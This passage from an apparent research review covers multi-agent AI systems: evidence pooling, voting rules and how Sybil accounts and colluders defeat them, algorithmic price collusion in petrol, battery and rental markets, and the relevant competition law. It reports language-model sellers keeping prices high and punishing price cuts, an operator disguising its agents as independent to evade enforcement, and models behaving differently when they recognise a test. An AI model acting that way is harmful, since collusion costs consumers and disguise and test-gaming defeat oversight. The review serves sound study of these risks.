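Giving each agent different documents should make their errors less correlated. That follows from the formula for the effective number of voters, but the group benefits only if the agents share what they found. Bin Tareaf gave all agents eight facts that favoured the worse of two candidates, and gave each agent two more from a pool that mostly favoured the better one. After discussion, only about 12 percent chose correctly. Groups of people often fail such tests too, because they discuss what everyone already knows.

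Agents that do share evidence need to know when two reports have the same origin, because how much the second report should count depends on how closely it is tied to the first. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a source that issues three reports, each right 65 percent of the time. The last column shows how confident an agent that started at even odds should be if all three reports agree.

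| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Counting each source once is right only in the last row. Shao and colleagues told four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to do this. These two had been almost exactly right when the reports were independent, but they followed the instruction in all 744 of those cases, and their answers ended about 21 percentage points from the correct probability, as a root-mean-square average. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

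A good record therefore has to show where a report came from and whether it is a copy or a fresh observation. The prompts in this experiment stated how closely the reports were related, but a real system would have to estimate this.

The record also has to be hard to forge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give less weight to exact repeats. But they also weigh a message by its claimed source, even when nothing verifies the claim, so anyone who can edit the text can give a message more weight by attributing it to a trusted source. Filters for near-identical text don't solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work in which differently worded passages passed such filters and created false corroboration. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that existing systems often log sources, but few also track how information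 passes between agents.

### Pricing votes

Voting rules can limit a bloc's power without changing what its members believe. Under quadratic voting, *n* votes on a proposal cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the tenth 19 more. Voters keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so those who care more buy more votes, but expressing a strong preference quickly becomes expensive.

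The rule assumes that voters act separately. Ten votes cost one voter 100 credits, but a group can share them out:

| Voters sharing the ten votes | Votes each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under quadratic voting, *k* voters who split *n* votes equally pay a total of *n*²/*k*. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that quadratic pricing is the only efficient way to price votes under certain conditions, including that each voter takes the price of influence as given. It also cites a result that quadratic voting can do worse than ordinary token voting when some voters know more than others, because the rising price can lead better-informed voters to abstain.

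Two voters can also gain by trading support. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. If each has 100 tokens and spends them all on its own project, each project gets √100, or 10 votes. If both voters instead put 50 tokens on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or 14.1 votes, which is 41 percent more for the same number of tokens.

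One operator with many accounts can vote as a bloc without a partner. Suppose a DAO gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, and 100 honest members hold 10,000 tokens each, for a total of 10,000 votes. An attacker can match them by spreading 10,000 tokens over 10,000 accounts, using 1 percent as many tokens as the honest members hold. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that splitting accounts defeats a wide class of such rules, and measures the weakness on 50 real DAO proposals.

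### Discounts for voters who move together

Another approach is to give less weight to a group whose members usually agree. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this in 2019 for quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool to match donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If ten donors give $1 each, the project receives (10 × √1)², or $100, of which $90 comes from the pool. That $90 works out to $2 for each of the 45 pairs of donors.

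Pairwise-bounded funding limits what any pair can draw. In a simplified form, a pair that would have drawn *m* dollars across all projects draws

*m* × *M* / (*M* + *m*)

which is always less than the limit *M*. With a limit of $1, ten colluding accounts that give $100 each draw less than $45 instead of $9,000. But ten honest donors who give $1 each also lose, because their match falls from $90 to $30. And the number of pairs grows quickly. An operator with 100 accounts has 4,950 pairs and can draw up to $4,950.

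A voting rule could apply the same idea to voting records. By the effective-number formula, ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 would have about 1.4 votes between them. The rule would also penalise agents that agree because they are all correct, and an operator could avoid the penalty by having its agents disagree on proposals it doesn't care about.

### Secret ballots, caps and supermajorities

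A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy because the seller can't prove how it voted. Some blockchain systems also let a voter secretly replace a vote after showing it to a buyer. Secrecy doesn't stop an operator that controls many agents, because the operator doesn't need proof of how its own programs voted. *Concave is the New Linear* confirms that private versions of quadratic voting are just as vulnerable as public ones to a voter splitting into several accounts. Secret ballots also conflict with discounting the votes of correlated voters, because whoever calculates the discount needs to see how each account voted.

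Caps on voting weight are simpler but have the same weakness. If no account may cast more than 5 percent of all votes, a member with 40 percent of the tokens can divide them among eight accounts and keep its full power.

Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for a bloc to pass proposals but easier for it to block them. The earlier bloc of 20 among 100 voters won 98 percent of the time when it needed 51 votes, but it wins about 7 percent of the time when it needs 67. If the bloc instead opposes a proposal that each of the other 80 voters has a 75 percent chance of supporting, the proposal passes 99 percent of the time when it needs 51 votes and 4 percent of the time when it needs 67.

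High thresholds therefore make the most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that nobody can undo a finalised blockchain transaction, so a DAO that loses its funds in a captured vote may never recover them. Routine decisions may not justify a high threshold, because it lets a small bloc veto them.

### One operator, many agents

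Most of these rules fail under a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many voters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an operator that presents its agents as independent decision-makers to evade competition enforcement and reputation systems. AI makes the attack easier to disguise because each agent can have its own persona and writing style.

The direct way to stop one operator from voting many times is to verify who runs each agent and give each operator one vote, or a capped share of the votes. But operators' votes still won't be independent if they all use the same model. Mixing models reduces shared errors, as the betting experiments showed, so a group may need both rules.

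The evidence on these voting rules comes from proofs, worked examples and human token votes. The table lists the choices with their costs.

| Choice | Effect | Evidence | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More links between groups | Fewer camps, but faster drift if the model leans one way | Weak; two small models, one topic (Cau and colleagues) | Unity against protection from a shared leaning |
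| Varied personalities | More varied opinions and more contact between sides | Moderate; two of three models (Bin Tareaf) | Diversity against quick agreement |
| Comparison runs without a campaign | Separates influence from drift, but reduces neither | Good in simulation; eight claims (Nasim and Fay) | Extra runs; campaigners may not argue their side |
| Hiding others' choices until each agent has answered | Less herding | Strong for herding, untested for accuracy; 13 models (Hashemi and colleagues) | Independence against speed |
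| Separate evidence for each agent | Less correlated errors | Mostly theory; agents often failed to pool their facts (Bin Tareaf) | Time spent sharing evidence |
| Counting each source once | Less double counting of copies | Tested on four models, with mixed results (Shao and colleagues) | Discards evidence when reports are not copies |
| Quadratic voting | Weakens a single strong voter | Proofs and human token votes | Cheap for colluders and split accounts |
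| Discounts for correlated voters | Weaken blocs | Theory | Penalise honest agreement; need open voting records |
| Secret ballots | Make votes harder to buy | Theory | Hide blocs from auditors |
| Caps on voting weight | Weaken large holders | Theory | Fail if holders can split accounts |
| Supermajorities | Fewer proposals passed by a bloc | Theory | Safety against speed; small blocs gain a veto |
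| One vote per verified operator | Stops one party from posing as many | Theory | Less privacy; operators may share a model |

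## Do the simulations predict what deployed agents do?

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with one price changed, but not a real one. In field studies, they have to infer agents' behavior from prices, bids or posts, often without knowing which software produced them. These studies support the prediction that competing pricing programs can raise prices, but give much less support to the idea that large populations of agents drift together.

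### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compares margins before and after stations adopted the software, using the reports that stations must make to a public authority every time they change a price.

No public record showed which stations had done so, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article of the same title. The researchers used four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week of the sharpest change, or break, in a station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each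 other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

A station's manager might buy software and also raise margins for an unrelated reason. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters is unlikely to base its decision on conditions at one station. This correction would fail if brands also changed their pricing policy in other ways when they adopted the software.

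Adopting the software raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so the software probably affected competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

The speed at which rivals respond may explain why one adopter was not enough. In the two-price market described earlier, a seller that undercuts gains 5 in each period before its rival responds and loses 4 in each period of the price war that follows. If the rival responds after one period, the losses from a two-period price war exceed the gain. If the rival takes ten periods, the war has to last thirteen periods for the losses to exceed the gain. Undercutting a slow human competitor therefore remains profitable.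 Keppo and colleagues suggest instead that coordination may require similar algorithms, but the petrol data don't show which software each station used.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted. That draft used three markers of adoption and put the average increase at 9 percent. Its figure for markets with full adoption, 38 percent, was similar to the later version's, so the average is more sensitive than the full-adoption figure to how the researchers identified adopters.

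The year-long delay suggests that the programs were learning, but not as the simulated sellers did. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), petrol prices changed about once an hour. At that rate, a million learning steps would take 114 years. Commercial programs may learn faster because they first train on past data, as Clark and Ershov note. The delay could also have other causes, such as managers overriding the software until they trusted it.

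Where all stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern is consistent with retaliation, but it doesn't meet the standard of Tran and Yu's audit, which requires a response stronger than the one that would maximise the seller's current profit. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study.

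### Competitors that share a provider

Competitors can also coordinate through a common supplier, which simulations of separate sellers leave out. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia's electricity market. Owners set broad goals, such as how much risk to accept, and software writes the bids. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose provider is known.

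Eschenbaum looked for evening periods in which a battery had offered some of its power above the market price and so left it unsold. He lowered that offer, recalculated the market outcome, and compared the owner's extra profit with the losses of other batteries that used the same provider. Suppose the sale would have earned the owner $100 and cost those other batteries $150. If the bid gives their profits a weight of λ, holding the power back makes sense when

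100 − 150λ < 0

so λ must be above 2/3. An owner that cared only about its own profit would have a λ of 0 and would sell.

The estimated weight was close to 1, as if the batteries had one owner, only where a provider ran roughly 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30 percent, there was no sign of the effect. Above 70 percent, one owner usually dominated, and there were too few cases for the test.

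Batteries that share a provider might also share some cost or location that explains their bids. To test this, Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different providers, and none fitted the pattern as well as the real groups. He estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. This is good evidence that shared software can weaken competition, although it comes from a single working paper that infers conduct from bids. It doesn't establish that either company designed its software to weaken competition. It also isn't evidence of enforcement, because a program that bids for several firms can coordinate them without any threat.

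Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. A study by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao, described in Knowledge at Wharton, used nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon and found lower prices in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. Sellers on Amazon bid for visibility in search results, and their prices reflect that cost. Programs that avoid outbidding each other could therefore lower prices even while they coordinate.

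### Software that advises people

Firms may also ask software for advice and set the price themselves. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found in an experiment that access to a language-model adviser did not significantly raise prices, although 74 percent of participants in that group sent it at least one message. Nudges to avoid price wars did raise prices. The largest increase came when participants saw a recommendation for a specific cooperative strategy and could adopt it with one click. The design of a seller's dashboard may therefore affect prices more than access to a chatbot does.

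*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and found only limited evidence that it helped them collude. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because firms that expect an algorithm to be collusive and profitable would adopt it more often. Simulations leave out this choice, which tends to make cartels look more common than they would be in practice.

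Evidence from language models that set real prices is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. They mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set prices in a small real shop, but a single shop can't form a cartel. In Marketplace Pulse's 2026 survey, *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*, 83 percent of online sellers used AI in their business, mostly to write listings and create images.

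### Moltbook, a network of agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which lets researchers observe a population that no experimenter assembled. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracked changes in the meaning of agents' posts. Most agents changed only modestly, in different directions, and did not move closer to the network's average content. The agents that posted most changed least, though this may be partly because an average over many posts fluctuates less by chance.

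*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more signs of influence. After an agent received many upvotes on a post, it posted more often and moved further from its stated persona. Agents also adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and objected when others broke them. Early hostile posts made later replies in the same thread more hostile, but agents usually withdrew from conflicts instead of escalating them.

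Both findings can be true, since agents may copy local customs while the network as a whole stays varied. Neither shows whether opinions drifted, because an agent can switch from writing about software to writing about philosophy without changing any of its opinions.

It is also unclear how much people steered these agents. If an owner rewrites an agent's persona or tells it what to post, the result looks the same in the record as influence from other agents.

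In El and colleagues' laboratory experiments, agents had to keep answering the same statement, whereas agents on Moltbook can change the subject or leave. The Moltbook agents' lack of convergence suggests that laboratory discussions exaggerate how strongly agents influence each other in open networks. A committee of agents that must vote on the same proposal is more like the laboratory setting than Moltbook is.

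### Which way the simulations err

The table shows how common features of the simulations probably bias their results. "Too high" means that a feature makes cartels, drift or blocs look more likely than they would be in practice.

| Feature | Cartels | Drift and blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Too high; coordination usually gets harder with more sellers | Too high for one agent's influence, too low for a small bloc's power in a large electorate |
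| Short horizons | Too low for programs that learn slowly | Either way; shifts can build up or reverse |
| One model per society | Often too high, though some mixed markets were more collusive | Too high for shared errors, if real groups mix models |
| Simple demand, or one fixed question | Too high; sellers can easily notice price cuts | Too high; agents can't avoid the subject |
| Wording of the prompt | Either way | Either way |
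| Models that recognise a test | Too low if they act cautiously, too high if they treat it as a game | Toward the answers that researchers seem to expect |
| Replaced model versions | Probably too high, on limited evidence | Unknown |

Assuming that agents are copies of one model is realistic where one vendor dominates. In the Australian periods that showed coordination, a provider's capacity near the market price belonged to an average of 2.2 separate firms.

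Standard pricing games also let a seller serve any number of customers. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that this exaggerates the incentive to form a cartel in markets where businesses have limited space. The owner of a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a competitor, so the owner competes less for them and has less to gain from collusion.

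The way a firm connects a language model to its market can matter as much as the prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers of identical goods, where competition should push prices down to about cost. In markets where every seller was a copy of the same agent, agents that chose a price every period, with the full record of competitors' prices, kept prices high. Agents moved toward competitive prices when they updated only every 25 periods, worked from summaries of past profits, and gave a probability for each possible price, from which a program then drew.

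The second arrangement calls the model less often, so it is much cheaper and therefore attractive for low-value goods. Fish and colleagues used the first arrangement, so their results may overstate the risk in those markets. But Bichler and colleagues also found that prices could stay above cost when one seller used the first arrangement and another used the second.

The effect of test recognition is harder to estimate. A model that suspects a test may avoid conduct that looks illegal, or it may assume that no real customer will pay the price it sets and try to win. Some agents in Hall and colleagues' overwork study recognised that they were in a study, but nobody can compare their answers with those the same agents would have given if they hadn't.

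The earlier results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that newer models collude less often or less profitably. But GPT-5.2 punished price cuts in Tran and Yu's audit, so a newer model may enforce a cartel better when it forms one.

### What competition law reaches

Competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows firms to coordinate without an agreement. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* says that courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as exchanges of sensitive information, but need more than parallel prices. Clark and Ershov think a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions. Two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to punish price cuts would probably not be liable.

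Shared data can connect competitors' pricing decisions. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage over its rent-setting software. Several states joined the case, and landlords were added as defendants. According to Mealey's (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage used landlords' nonpublic information in its software to align rents. In November 2025 RealPage consented to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), without a trial or any admission.

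According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the judgment would stop the software from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. RealPage could still train its models on nonpublic data if the data were at least 12 months old, but it would have to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases. PRIA (2026), a service that summarises federal notices, adds that a monitor would oversee compliance for three years.

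These terms bind RealPage once the court approves them. The court issued one *Final Judgment* (2026) in the case in March, and Mealey's reported another, for the landlord LivCor, on 1 July. The judgments restrict the use of data, but landlords may still charge high rents that they set independently.

California's *AB 325* covers all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Governor Newsom signed it on 6 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

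The office of Aguiar-Curry, the bill's author, says the bill closes loopholes that let firms coordinate secretly (2025). According to a commentary on Mondaq, the law may prohibit little that was legal before, because a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion. The law may have a larger effect on lawsuits, because a plaintiff must describe a plausible conspiracy but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law does not affect firms that use their own pricing tools, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

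Some economists would go further and judge firms by their prices or by the pricing rules in their software, since buyers lose the same amount with or without an agreement. The main objection is that this would punish lawful independent pricing. A station that raises its price because its only competitor did so has not made an agreement, yet a court would have to tell it what to charge instead. The court would also have to work out the firm's costs, which is a problem with Hartline and colleagues' audit too.

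Rules on shared data avoid that calculation, but they can also prohibit sharing useful information. Froeb and colleagues argue that sharing occupancy data makes firms compete harder, because they can respond to actual conditions instead of average ones. A 2025 reform in Australia made more information about stored energy public. Eschenbaum found that the reform helped batteries sell power when power was scarce, but also made the bids of batteries with the same provider move together more closely.

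Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that retaliate against price cuts. They also propose a census of the software that petrol stations use. Rules on common algorithms could address the higher margins if local competitors mostly share a vendor, but would not affect them if the competitors use different programs that learned separately.
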